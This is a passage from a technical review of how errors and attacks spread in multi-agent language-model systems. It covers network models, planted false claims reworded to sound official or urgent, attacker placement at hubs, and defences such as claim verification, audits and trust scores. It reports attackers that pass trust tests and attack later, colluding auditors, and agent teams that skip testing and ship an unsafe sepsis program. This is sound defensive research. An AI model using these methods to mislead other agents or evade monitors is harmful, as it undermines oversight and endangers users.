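| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

The table also gives a rough upper limit on how far an error could spread if the removed agents were immune instead. With 5% of agents immune (about 2,000), a connected group containing 59% of the network would remain. This limit is high because the test assumes that every comment links two agents in both directions and always passes errors on.

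In reality the two directions differ. An agent that comments on a post has presumably read it into its context, but the agent that wrote the post may never read the comment. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days received no reply. Errors from the most commented-on agents would therefore reach the most readers directly, although removing the top 1% of these agents barely affects connectivity. The most active commenters mainly read a lot, which exposes them to errors, and whether they pass those errors on depends on who reads their comments.

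Hubs on Moltbook also tend to interact with agents that have few links, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). This should make protecting hubs more effective, because an agent with few links is less likely to receive an error from elsewhere. But the same study also found tightly knit local groups, in which errors can spread without passing through a hub.

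None of this measures how errors spread. Holtz also found that 34% of messages on Moltbook were exact copies of viral templates, so text does spread there. But an agent can copy a message without believing it or acting on it.

### What the small experiments look like

The controlled experiments use star, chain and mesh networks with a few agents. Xie and colleagues ran six agent frameworks with three or four agents each, and fitted their model to networks of five agents. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) used four, six or eight agents.

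In a star of four agents, the hub has three links and each worker has one, whereas the most popular agent on Moltbook has about 170 times as many commenters as the median one. Protecting the hub of a four-agent star means protecting a quarter of the agents, so experiments on such small stars can't show that protecting a tiny fraction is enough. They can show how an error moves through a planner, which is useful because many working systems are small stars.

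### One error, six frameworks

To imitate an accidental error, Xie and colleagues put plausible but outdated information into the instructions of one agent, usually the first to act. They recorded which agents stated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had.

The layouts differed mainly in how fast the error spread. In chains it moved forward one agent at a time. In stars it spread to the workers as soon as the central agent had adopted it, and in meshes it reached nearly every agent within three steps. Some of the agents were reviewers or testers, but they didn't reliably stop the error.

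These figures are close to a worst case, because the error was in an agent's own instructions, which developers train models to follow. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues sent a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the final product. The claim almost never did when stated plainly, except in MetaGPT on one set of tasks, where it affected the product in 47% of runs. When they reworded the claim to sound official or urgent, it did so in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

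Wording can matter as much as layout. CrewAI and LangGraph are both four-agent star networks, yet the reworded claims succeeded about twice as often in LangGraph. The difference must come from something the network diagram leaves out, such as how the central agent words its instructions or decides which reports to use.

### An error at the hub and an error at a worker

The most direct evidence on hubs comes from a comparison of starting points in the two star frameworks.

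| Framework | Error starts at the central agent | Error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The percentages are infection rates. Xie and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a worker's error can reach the other workers only if the central agent adopts it first.

The figures for workers are surprisingly low, though. With four agents, a worker that held the error and passed it to nobody would account for 25%. If the percentages are averages over all the agents, then in many runs even the worker with the planted error never stated or used it. This could happen in LangGraph because the supervisor chooses which worker acts next and may never choose that one. Part of the gap may therefore come from runs in which the worker never stated or used the error, rather than from the supervisor filtering it out.

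The gap is also much larger than the fitted model predicts. Xie and colleagues use a single transmission rate $\beta$ for every link, and from attack logs they estimate $\beta = 0.47$ and a recovery rate $\delta = 0$ for LangGraph. With those values, an error that starts at one worker in a star of four should reach about 88% of the agents within five rounds, but the measured figure was 9.7%.

One explanation is that errors spread at a higher rate from planner to worker than from worker to planner. A worker treats the planner's message as an order, but the planner can ignore a worker's report. If so, the planner in these frameworks already resists its workers' errors fairly well, and making it more sceptical of them would help less. Errors that arise in the planner, or reach it from a user or a tool, would be the bigger danger. Xie and colleagues don't estimate separate rates for the two directions,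 so this remains a guess.

### Fitted rates of transmission and recovery

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ in two ways. They planted a random codeword in networks of five agents and watched it spread for five rounds, repeating this 20 times per layout. They also fitted the same model to the logs of their attacks on the six frameworks.

| Setting | Transmission rate $\beta$ | Recovery rate $\delta$ |
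|---|---|---|
| Codeword, star | 0.67 | 0 |
| Codeword, chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Codeword, mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 |
| Attack logs, LangGraph (star) | 0.47 | 0 |
| Attack logs, CrewAI (star) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Attack logs, LangChain (chain) | 0.985 | 0.002 |
| Attack logs, MetaGPT (chain) | 0.593 | 0 |
| Attack logs, AutoGen (mesh) | 0.363 | 0.002 |
| Attack logs, CAMEL (mesh) | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Meshes have lower rates but still aren't safe. In the codeword test, each agent read four others. If all four held the codeword, the agent's chance of adopting it in the next round was $1 - 0.63^4$, or about 84%.

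The recovery rate is close to zero throughout the table. In two other fits to undefended systems, Xie and colleagues found higher rates, 0.08 for LangGraph (with $\beta$ at 0.42) and 0.10 for AutoGen (with $\beta$ at 0.26). Even at those rates, an agent that holds the error keeps it for ten rounds or more on average.

The codeword test may understate recovery. A random codeword isn't true or false, so an agent has no grounds for rejecting it. Once every agent in a trial had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted the trial as fully infected for all remaining rounds, so later recovery could not appear in the data. Five rounds are also too few to measure slow recovery well. The attack logs involve real claims, but agents in those runs had no strong reason to recheck a claim they had already accepted.

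Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as agents build on them. When they corrected an error at step 2, 4 or 6, they found that 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively, had already used it. Later correction therefore leaves more work to repair. But these counts would rise with delay in almost any system, so they aren't evidence that agents resist late correction more.

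### What near-zero recovery means for protection

With recovery this low, almost any network with feedback meets the condition for early growth, $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. Xie and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their numbers. In the 30-worker star, the spectral radius $\rho$ is about 5.5, so with $\delta = 0.08$, growth stops only if $\beta$ falls below 0.015, about a thirtieth of the fitted 0.42. If $\delta$ is zero, growth stops only with complete immunity.

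This still holds if planners are much more sceptical than workers. Let $\beta_{\text{down}}$ be the transmission rate from planner to worker and $\beta_{\text{up}}$ the rate from worker to planner. For a star with 30 workers, the condition becomes

$$\sqrt{30\,\beta_{\text{down}}\,\beta_{\text{up}}} > \delta.$$

With $\beta_{\text{down}} = 0.47$ and $\beta_{\text{up}}$ as low as 0.01, the left side is about 0.38, well above the highest recovery rate Xie and colleagues report.

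When agents hardly ever drop an error, the layout matters mainly through the paths that it offers. Given enough rounds, the error reaches every agent that it has a path to. An immune planner therefore helps only to the extent that it cuts paths. Suppose the planner in the 30-worker example is immune and an error starts at one worker:

- If the workers don't read each other ($d = 0$), the error stays with that worker.
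- If they work in pairs ($d = 1$), it can reach one more, although the criterion predicts growth.
- If they form one ring in which each reads two neighbours ($d = 2$), it can eventually reach all 30.

Lower transmission still slows the error. In the ring, the error spreads in both directions, and each end advances with probability $\beta$ per round. With $\beta = 0.42$ and no recovery, it reaches about nine workers in ten rounds. At a tenth of that rate, it reaches about two. Many tasks end after a few rounds, so a slower error may not do much harm. But in a system that runs for weeks with a shared memory, only cutting paths or some form of recovery will contain it.

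The criterion can't predict how errors spread in chains, because chains have no feedback. In the experiments, the error reached the last agent in most runs, but it is less likely to do so in a longer chain. With the codeword rate of 0.92 per handoff and no second attempts, an error would reach the end of a chain of 31 agents only 8% of the time, compared with 64% at the LangChain rate of 0.985. An immune agent protects every agent after it in the chain, so it is more useful near the start than near the end, even though nearly all the agents have the same degree.

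### Agents that move towards their neighbours' views

The epidemic model treats an error as something that an agent either holds or doesn't. Abedini and colleagues instead let each agent hold a degree of belief in each possible answer. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group influence each other's opinions. In each round, agent $i$ updates its belief $b_i$ as follows:

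$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t).$$

The first term pulls the agent back to $s_i$, its view before it heard from anyone. The strength of this pull, $\gamma_i$, is the agent's stubbornness. The second term keeps part of its current belief, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much it resists its peers. The third term moves it towards a weighted average of its peers' beliefs, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$ and the weights add up to 1.

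For example, with $\gamma = 1/3$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, each term has a weight of one third. Suppose an agent first put 90% on the right answer and now puts 75% on it, while its peers average 30%. Its next belief is the mean of the three, 65%. If the peers stay at 30%, the agent eventually settles at 60%, halfway between its first view and theirs.

In general, an agent's final belief is a mix of its own first view and its peers' final view. The weight on the peers is

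$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha},$$

which is 0.5 in this example. Influence in this model is gradual. An agent has no threshold at which it suddenly adopts a claim, and twice the weight on a persuasive neighbour gives twice the immediate pull.

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on teams of agents that answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and ToolBench, which tests the choice of software tools. The agents talked in ordinary language and reported their probabilities for each answer. The researchers then fitted the model's parameters to those probabilities.

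The fitted model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. Predicting those later rounds is easier than it sounds, because beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six language models.

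### How much of the outcome does an attacker control?

Now suppose that one of $N$ agents is an attacker that never changes its view. Abedini and colleagues derive the attacker's share of the outcome, which is the weight of its view in the final average belief of all $N$ agents. If every honest agent has the same $\psi$, and $w$ is the weight that honest agents give to the attacker when they also have other peers, the shares are

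$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1 + (N-1)\psi}{N},$$

$$r_{\text{mesh}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w(N-1)\psi}{N\bigl(1-\psi(1-w)\bigr)},$$

$$r_{\text{worker}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w\psi\bigl(1+(N-2)\psi\bigr)}{N\bigl(1-\psi^2(1-w)\bigr)}.$$

The $1/N$ in each formula is the attacker's own belief, which counts towards the average. The rest is its influence on the others.

In an example with six agents, $\psi = 0.5$ and each agent pays equal attention to its five peers, so $w = 0.2$. If the attacker is the hub of a star, the workers receive messages only from the attacker, which determines half of each worker's final view. Averaged over all six agents, including the attacker itself, the attacker's share is $(1 + 5 \times 0.5)/6$, or 0.58.

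In a mesh, each honest agent also hears four other honest agents, whose views have already moved towards the attacker's. If $x$ is the attacker's weight in an honest agent's final view, then $x = 0.5\,(0.2 + 0.8x)$, which gives $x = 0.17$ and a share of 0.31.

When the attacker is a worker in a star, the honest hub puts a weight of 0.125 on the attacker's view. The other workers receive that view only through the hub, at half the weight, 0.0625. The attacker's share is then 0.23.

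The first two columns of figures below come from the formulas with $\psi = 0.5$ and equal attention. The last column shows results from six-agent experiments, averaged over six language models, both question sets and four prompts that made the honest agents more or less stubborn and persuasive.

| Attacker's position | Share of outcome, 6 agents | Share of outcome, 31 agents | Measured success rate, 6 agents |
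|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Member of a mesh | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Worker in a star | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The close match between the first and last columns is largely a coincidence. The success rate is the fraction of honest agents who start with the right answer and end with a wrong one, on questions that all of them answer correctly when no attacker is present. It counts changed answers and leaves out the attacker, while the formula adds up degrees of belief and includes the attacker. Averaged over the honest agents only, the weights of the attacker's view are 0.50, 0.17 and 0.075. The value $\psi = 0.5$ is also illustrative rather than measured.

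Abedini and colleagues prove that, with at least three agents and any $\psi$ and $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, a hub attacker has the largest share and a worker the smallest. The success rates measured in the experiments confirm this order across the language models.

### Larger systems and more agreeable agents

The column for 31 agents suggests that the hub becomes more important relative to other positions as a system grows. With equal attention, the share of an attacker in a mesh or at a worker tends to zero, while a hub attacker's share tends to $\psi$ because each worker still takes input only from the hub. In the experiments, going from four to eight agents generally reduced the attacker's success rate, but the reduction was smallest when the attacker was the hub.

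This result depends on the assumption of equal attention. An attacker persuasive enough to keep 20% of everyone's attention, however many agents there are, would still have a share of about 0.17 in a very large mesh. A worker that holds 20% of the hub's attention keeps a share of about 0.06.

Abedini and colleagues also calculate when the attacker controls more than half of the outcome. With six agents, an attacker at the hub does so if $\psi$ exceeds 0.4. At $\psi = 0.5$, an attacker in a mesh needs two thirds of everyone's attention, and an attacking worker in a star can't reach that level of control even with all of the hub's attention.

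All of this assumes that honest agents partly hold on to their first view. If they don't ($\gamma = 0$), a single attacker that never changes its view eventually converts every connected agent, and its position affects only how long this takes. The epidemic model behaves the same way when recovery is zero. Starting at a hub therefore helps an error most when agents resist somewhat, or when the work ends before an error that started elsewhere has had time to spread.

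The language model matters about as much as the attacker's position. With no defence and one fixed set of prompts, the attacker's average success rate over the three positions was 0.49 against teams on Ministral-3-14B and 0.09 against teams on GPT-OSS-120B. Switching from Ministral to GPT-OSS would therefore reduce the success rate more, in absolute terms, than moving the attacker from a mesh to a worker position. The comparison is rough, since the agents' tasks were short quizzes and each team ran on a single model.

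### Corrupted hubs and protected hubs

These placement experiments treat the hub as a source of error, and they show that an error does much less harm when it starts at a worker than when it starts at a planner. In the comparison runs, the hub was an ordinary agent, no harder to mislead than the others. So the fall in success from 0.65 to 0.24 measures the benefit of keeping an attacker out of the hub's position, not the benefit of hardening an honest hub.

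A corrupted hub both spreads its own view and stops passing the honest workers' views to each other. In a mesh, those views dilute the attacker's influence. A backup channel between workers might therefore reduce the harm from a bad planner, but it would also let a worker's error reach other workers without passing through a good planner.

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a perfectly protected hub, one that holds the right answer and never changes it, would stop an attacker at a worker from influencing the other workers. With six agents, the attacker's share would fall from 0.23 to 0.17, which comes entirely from its own belief. The gain is small because an ordinary honest hub already passes on little of a single worker's view. A hub that never changes its answer would also ignore correct workers when it was wrong, and Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn agents find it harder to agree.

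## What happens when only the hubs are protected?

In theory, a hub that never adopts an error stops it from spreading, as long as the workers communicate only through that hub. No published experiment seems to have protected a hub while leaving all the other agents undefended. The closest experiments either add checks at hubs in systems that already have some protection elsewhere, or audit the best-connected agents and sometimes others. Extra checks at hubs helped a lot in one star network, slightly in a chain and not at all in a mesh. In software teams, giving one ordinary worker authority over safety worked better than having the planner review everything.

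### An immune hub in a star

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, $\psi$ is the weight of the peers' views in an agent's final view. Suppose the planner $c$ has its own weight $\psi_c$, and one worker is an attacker whose view $s_a$ never changes. The equations of Abedini and colleagues for a star then amount to

$$b_c = (1-\psi_c)\,s_c + \psi_c\Bigl(w\,s_a + \sum_j w_j b_j\Bigr), \qquad b_i = (1-\psi)\,s_i + \psi\, b_c.$$

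Here $s$ stands for a first view and $b$ for a final view. The planner gives weight $w$ to the attacker and $w_j$ to honest worker $j$. An honest worker $i$ receives input only from the planner, so the attacker can influence it only through the planner's final view, $b_c$.

An immune planner has $\psi_c = 0$. The equations become

$$b_c = s_c, \qquad b_i = (1-\psi)\,s_i + \psi\, s_c,$$

and $s_a$ has dropped out of both. The attacker no longer affects any other agent, however persuasive it is and however many workers there are.

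But the workers still take in the planner's first view, right or wrong, just as they would take in the view of an attacker at the hub. A planner that ignores its workers is therefore safe only if it starts with the right answer or can get it from another source.

Partial hardening also helps in this model. The attacker's weight in another worker's final view is

$$x = \frac{\psi\,\psi_c\,w}{1-\psi\,\psi_c(1-w)}.$$

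With six agents, $\psi = 0.5$ and equal attention ($w = 0.2$), this is 6.3% for an ordinary planner with $\psi_c = 0.5$. It falls to 2.8% at $\psi_c = 0.25$ and 1.0% at $\psi_c = 0.1$. In the epidemic model without recovery, by contrast, a partly hardened planner only delays the error.

### When workers also read each other

The result no longer holds once workers are linked to each other. Suppose all six agents read each other and the planner is immune. An honest worker gives a fifth of its attention to the attacker, a fifth to the planner and three fifths to the other honest workers. The attacker's weight $x$ in that worker's final view satisfies $x = 0.5\,(0.2 + 0.6x)$, which gives 14%. With an ordinary planner the weight is 17%, so immunity removes only about a seventh of the attacker's influence.

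With fewer links, the damage stays more local. In a ring version of the 30-worker example, each worker reads the planner and two neighbours. If the planner is immune and attention is equal, the attacker's weight is 17% in the views of its two neighbours, 3% two steps away and 0.5% three steps away. But in the epidemic model without recovery, the error eventually reaches all 30 workers in the ring.

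Which model fits better probably depends on whether the workers have beliefs of their own about the question. For a quiz question, they usually do. But a worker that reads "pandas-v2" in another agent's file may have no earlier belief about the right package to return to. For project facts like this, even a few links between workers could undo most of what an immune planner achieves.

### The missing experiment

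A direct test would compare four versions of the same system: one with no hardening, one with only the hub hardened, one with only a randomly chosen worker hardened in the same way, and one with every agent hardened. It would introduce errors at workers, at tools and at the hub, and vary how many links the workers have with each other. None of the experiments below does this.

Abedini and colleagues use a similar method, but they harden all the honest agents rather than only the hubs. In one test, they used prompts to make these agents more stubborn and more persuasive. This usually reduced the attacker's success, though it made little difference with Ministral-3-14B.

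In another test, the system's owner graded each agent on ten questions with known answers, put a trust score next to each agent's messages, and told the agents reading them to rely on the scores. In a star, this is a way to lower $w$, the weight the planner gives the attacker's messages. The results below are averages over attackers at the hub, at a worker and in a mesh, so they don't isolate the effect on the hub.

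| Attacker's success rate | Qwen3-235B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Fixed trust scores | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Fixed scores, attacker answers the test questions correctly | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Same attacker, with scores updated on a random 20% of later questions | 0.08 | 0.36 |

Fixed scores made the system worse than no defence when the attacker behaved well during the test and attacked afterwards. A planner that assesses its workers only once could have the same weakness.

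### Splitting messages into claims

The most detailed evidence on extra protection at hubs comes from the message-checking layer that Xie and colleagues built. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, splits each outgoing message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. If the claim follows from the record, the layer lets it through. If it contradicts the record, the layer blocks it. Anything else counts as uncertain.
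3. The layer either passes uncertain claims on with a warning or verifies them, depending on the setting. To verify a claim, it looks for evidence in a knowledge base and asks GPT-4o-mini to judge. True claims join the record, the layer blocks false ones, and unresolved ones go on with a warning.
4. If a message contains a blocked claim, the layer returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

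The comparison in step 2 is cautious. In a test on claims labelled by people, the small model gave the right label only 71% of the time, but it let through just 2.3% of the claims that didn't follow from the record. The model therefore labels many true claims uncertain, so the choice of setting in step 3 matters.

When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking and rewriting, the final product was free of the planted error in only 3% of runs, about the same as the 2% with no defence in the same test. A planner that only flags doubtful claims may therefore protect very little.

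### Three levels of verification

In the three settings, the layer verifies either no uncertain claims, only those from hubs, or all of them. A hub here is an agent whose role is to combine, summarise or decide, regardless of how many links it has.

Xie and colleagues tested the settings on one framework per layout, with four agents in each. In every run they planted one false claim, which they worded plainly, as official policy or as an urgent security fix. Each combination of framework, wording and setting had 120 runs, made up of 60 tasks with two attempts each. The averages over all three frameworks were:

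| Uncertain claims that get verified | Final product free of the error | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 21,000 | 150 |
| Those from hubs | 93% | 31,000 | 180 |
| All | 94% | 58,000 | 218 |

A safe completion is a run that produces a usable result without the error. On these averages, hub verification looks like a bargain, with most of the benefit of full verification for about a quarter of the extra tokens. The results for separate layouts are less tidy. The differences were largest when the false claim sounded like official policy:

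| Framework | None verified | Hubs only | All verified | Thousand tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (star) | 58.3% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 14, 38, 38 |
| MetaGPT (chain) | 85.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% | 16, 23, 50 |
| AutoGen (mesh) | 96.7% | 95.0% | 100% | 30, 30, 78 |

In the LangGraph star, verifying only the claims from hubs worked as well as verifying everything, but it also added as much overhead. This is probably because nearly all the uncertain claims came from agents that counted as hubs, so both settings checked almost the same claims. In the AutoGen mesh, hub verification added no overhead, probably because hardly any agent there counted as a hub.

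That leaves the MetaGPT chain as the only real comparison between checking some agents and checking all of them. Compared with screening alone, over the three wordings, hub verification saved 6 more runs out of 360 and full verification saved 17 more. Hub verification gave about a third of the benefit of full verification and used about a fifth of the extra tokens. That ratio is favorable, but a difference of six runs is too small to rely on.

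Across all 1,080 runs per setting, hub verification saved 37 more runs than screening alone, and 33 of these were in LangGraph under the official-sounding claim. When the claim was an urgent security fix, LangGraph stayed at 76.7% in all three settings, so the extra verification didn't help there.

The benefit also depended on the task. On data-analysis tasks, hub verification raised the share of clean results from 83% to 98%. On general-knowledge questions, the share fell from 93% to 87% with hub verification and to 89% with full verification. This may be because the verifier sometimes confirmed a false claim, which then joined the record and passed every later check.

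### Screening everywhere and verification at hubs

The main limitation of this evidence is that steps 1 and 2 and the blocking in step 4 applied to every agent's messages in all three settings. The experiment therefore measures how much extra verification at hubs helps when every agent already has basic protection. It doesn't show what would happen if the workers had none.

The basic protection did most of the work. When the false claim sounded like official policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in about 98% of runs without a defence and about 14% with screening alone. The plainly worded claim seldom did so even without a defence. Xie and colleagues also fitted their epidemic model to runs with and without the layer:

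| Setting | Transmission rate $\beta$ | Agents holding the error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, no defence | 0.42 | 80% |
| LangGraph, screening only | 0.07 | 18% |
| LangGraph, all claims verified | 0.04 | 4% |
| AutoGen, no defence | 0.26 | 76% |
| AutoGen, screening only | 0.05 | 17% |
| AutoGen, all claims verified | 0.05 | 8% |

The fitted recovery rate $\delta$ was zero in all the defended runs, so by the criterion $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$ an error would still grow in each of them, though slowly. The layer kept the error small for the length of these runs, but the fits are not evidence that it would do so indefinitely.

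The figures for the three settings describe the final product, which in a star network usually depends on the central agent. Verification at the hub could therefore keep the error out of the product while some workers still hold it. This is enough if only the final report matters, but not if workers can install packages or change files on their own.

### Auditing the most influential agents

The *MAS-Shield* defence (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audits the 30% of agents that score highest for their position in the network. The score adds up three measures: how many links an agent has, how many shortest paths run through it, and how close it is to all the others.

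Three small language models first check a selected agent's answer. If all three approve it, the answer stands. Otherwise, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote. The first check alone wrongly flagged 11–13% of harmless answers, and adding the panel reduced this to 2–3%.

The main experiments used six workers, one of them malicious. Wang and colleagues compared their selection with auditing randomly chosen agents and with auditing everyone. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA questions:

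| Layout | No attack | Attack, no audit | Random agents audited | Influential agents audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 91.8% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Chain | 91.5% | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Tree | 90.7% | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Ring | 88.9% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Mesh | 90.9% | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

The results fit the network theory well. Protecting influential agents rather than random ones helped most in the star, where it recovered 96% of the lost accuracy instead of 74%. In the ring and the mesh, where all positions are alike, the choice of agents made almost no difference.

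This is the closest thing to a test of protecting hubs alone, but the audit can extend beyond the hubs. If it finds an error in a selected agent's answer, it also checks the agents that sent that agent messages; otherwise it skips them. Auditing a hub is therefore partly a way to detect errors, which the defence can then follow back to the worker that caused them. This probably also explains why auditing random agents worked so well, since the audit can trace an error to its source from any agent that has picked it up.

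Tracing an error back to its source has a clear advantage over making the hub immune, because the audit can block the attacker itself. In the theoretical star with an immune hub, the attacker keeps its false view and can still act on it.

The sizes of the systems also limit the comparison. Auditing 30% of six agents means auditing one or two, and in a star one of these is the hub. Wang and colleagues also ran systems of 10, 20 and 40 agents, and accuracy stayed close to normal when up to 10% of the agents were malicious. But auditing 30% of a 40-agent system means auditing 12 agents, many more than a few hubs.

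The audit added 14% to the running time without an attack and 26% with one, compared with 48% and 47% for a defence in which agents vote on every answer.

A checker that looks at every agent's work also becomes a hub. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues let malicious auditors collude with the malicious worker. With a single judge, accuracy in the star network fell to 59.8%, below the 68.7% without any audit. With their own defence, which spreads the decision over several auditors, accuracy stayed at 90.8%.

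### Routes that a protected hub leaves open

Errors can also start in a worker and spread through a hub that fails to recognise them. *BlindGuard* (2025) tested a method that detects compromised agents and cuts their outgoing links. It reports that in a star network, a corrupted central agent is easy to spot, and containing it protects most of the outer agents at once. But a corrupted outer agent that escapes detection can still send its claim to the centre, which distributes it to everyone. Protection at the hub must therefore cover the messages the hub receives as well as its initial beliefs.

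*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, makes the broader point that blocking one step leaves other routes open. An attack may enter one way, persist in a shared memory and gain authority somewhere else. Stopping the spread also doesn't undo what the error has already changed, such as saved files, login credentials or newly created agents. In the AI Village, even a perfectly sceptical planner could not have removed the empty file that led later agents to believe the contact list was real.

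An operator can protect individual links instead of agents. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks links by how much damage a false message on each would probably do, without needing records of past attacks. It combines the shape of the network with tests that remove a link, or replace its messages with empty filler, and measure how much accuracy falls on ordinary tasks.

Their ranking treats links to well-connected agents as less critical, other things being equal, because such an agent can compare a false message with others it receives. A link ranks as more critical if many shortest paths use it or if no other route exists. This partly contradicts the advice to protect the best-connected agents, though both support protecting a planner that is the only route between its workers.

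The top-ranked fifth of links accounted for more than half of the successful attacks on average. When Li and colleagues put a detector on those links, it prevented 32% of attacks, compared with 14% for a random fifth. About two thirds of the attacks still succeeded with the targeted detector, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3%, compared with 97.4% with random placement.

### A team in which nobody checks the whole

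A team can also fail without any agent passing on a false claim. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a star network of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that did everything.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals are incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

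The team scored 59 percentage points below the single agent with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points below it with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. With the other two models, the gap was 5 points or less. Team members were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, so they often didn't see how many patients it missed. When they did see the problem, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault lay outside their own part.

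Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of giving the hub, the manager, more responsibility. The manager reviewed every coder's work, reviewed it with instructions to look for safety problems, or received every safety concern and decided what to do. None of these reliably closed the gap. Reviews by other coders or dedicated reviewers didn't either, so the problem wasn't specific to the hub.

Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. In the other, the manager named one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. The table shows the average gain across five models, in percentage points, over the ordinary team. The second task was to build a news recommender, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles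 that weren't misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The test set contained 28 sepsis patients, so a 26-point gain means the program caught about seven more of them. The averages combine very different results across models. The safety lead added 79 points with Mythos Preview but nothing with Opus 4.1.

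The two changes seem to work in different ways. The safety lead made it more likely that someone tested the whole program and repaired it, and these behaviours statistically accounted for about three quarters of the gain on the sepsis task. That share is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned the changes but not the behaviours that followed. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part.

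The result for the specification is more favourable to protecting hubs than the result for the safety lead. The manager sent the specification to all eight coders, so a useful instruction spread through the hub's links. The safety lead had no more links than any other coder in the star, so an operator who ranked agents by number of links would not have picked it for special treatment. But it had access to the shared files and the authority to repair other agents' work. The manager could not make such repairs because it could read files but not edit them.

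A third set of tasks, writing proposals for consulting clients, gave a similar result. The researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command and gave it explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the model that showed the clearest gap on these tasks, a team with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. Adding a written specification raised the score further.

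## Does protecting hubs work when agents adopt an error only after several others have?

The case for immunising hubs comes from simple contagion, in which contact with one agent can be enough to pass on an error. If an agent adopts an error only after several of its contacts have, an immune hub rarely prevents adoption by itself, and the error can spread through closely linked groups of workers without passing through the hub. A protected hub can still help a lot if it would otherwise have adopted the error early, or if it openly contradicts the error. Experiments on language models have found both kinds of spreading. Agents tend to adopt a bare opinion only when several others support it, but if one agent uses a cheat that works, that can be enough for most others to copy it.

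### Count thresholds and fraction thresholds

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each node a threshold $\phi$ between 0 and 1. A node with $k$ contacts adopts when the number of adopters among them, $m$, satisfies

$$\frac{m}{k} \ge \phi.$$

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) studies behaviour that people take up only after several others have, such as joining a risky social movement. In its model, a node adopts the behaviour once at least $r$ of its contacts have, however many contacts it has in total.

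Whether the threshold is a count or a fraction matters most for hubs, which adopt errors much more easily under a count threshold. In the 30-worker example with $d = 4$, a worker reads five agents and the planner reads 30. A threshold of two fifths is the same as a threshold of two agents for a worker, but it means 12 agents for the planner. If each worker independently makes the error with a probability of 10%, the planner sees at least two wrong workers 82% of the time, but at least 12 only about once in 65,000 times.

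Watts called a node vulnerable if one adopting contact is enough to make it adopt, which under his rule means that its threshold $\phi$ is at most $1/k$, where $k$ is its number of contacts. With a threshold of two fifths, only agents with one or two contacts are vulnerable. A single error in a large network can start a cascade only if enough vulnerable nodes are linked to each other, and hubs are rarely vulnerable. More links can therefore make a network safer. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes how large cascades occur on random networks only when the average number of links lies between a lower and an upper limit. In a full mesh of 31 agents with a threshold of two fifths, one wrong agent converts nobody, although the mesh is the worst layout under simple contagion.

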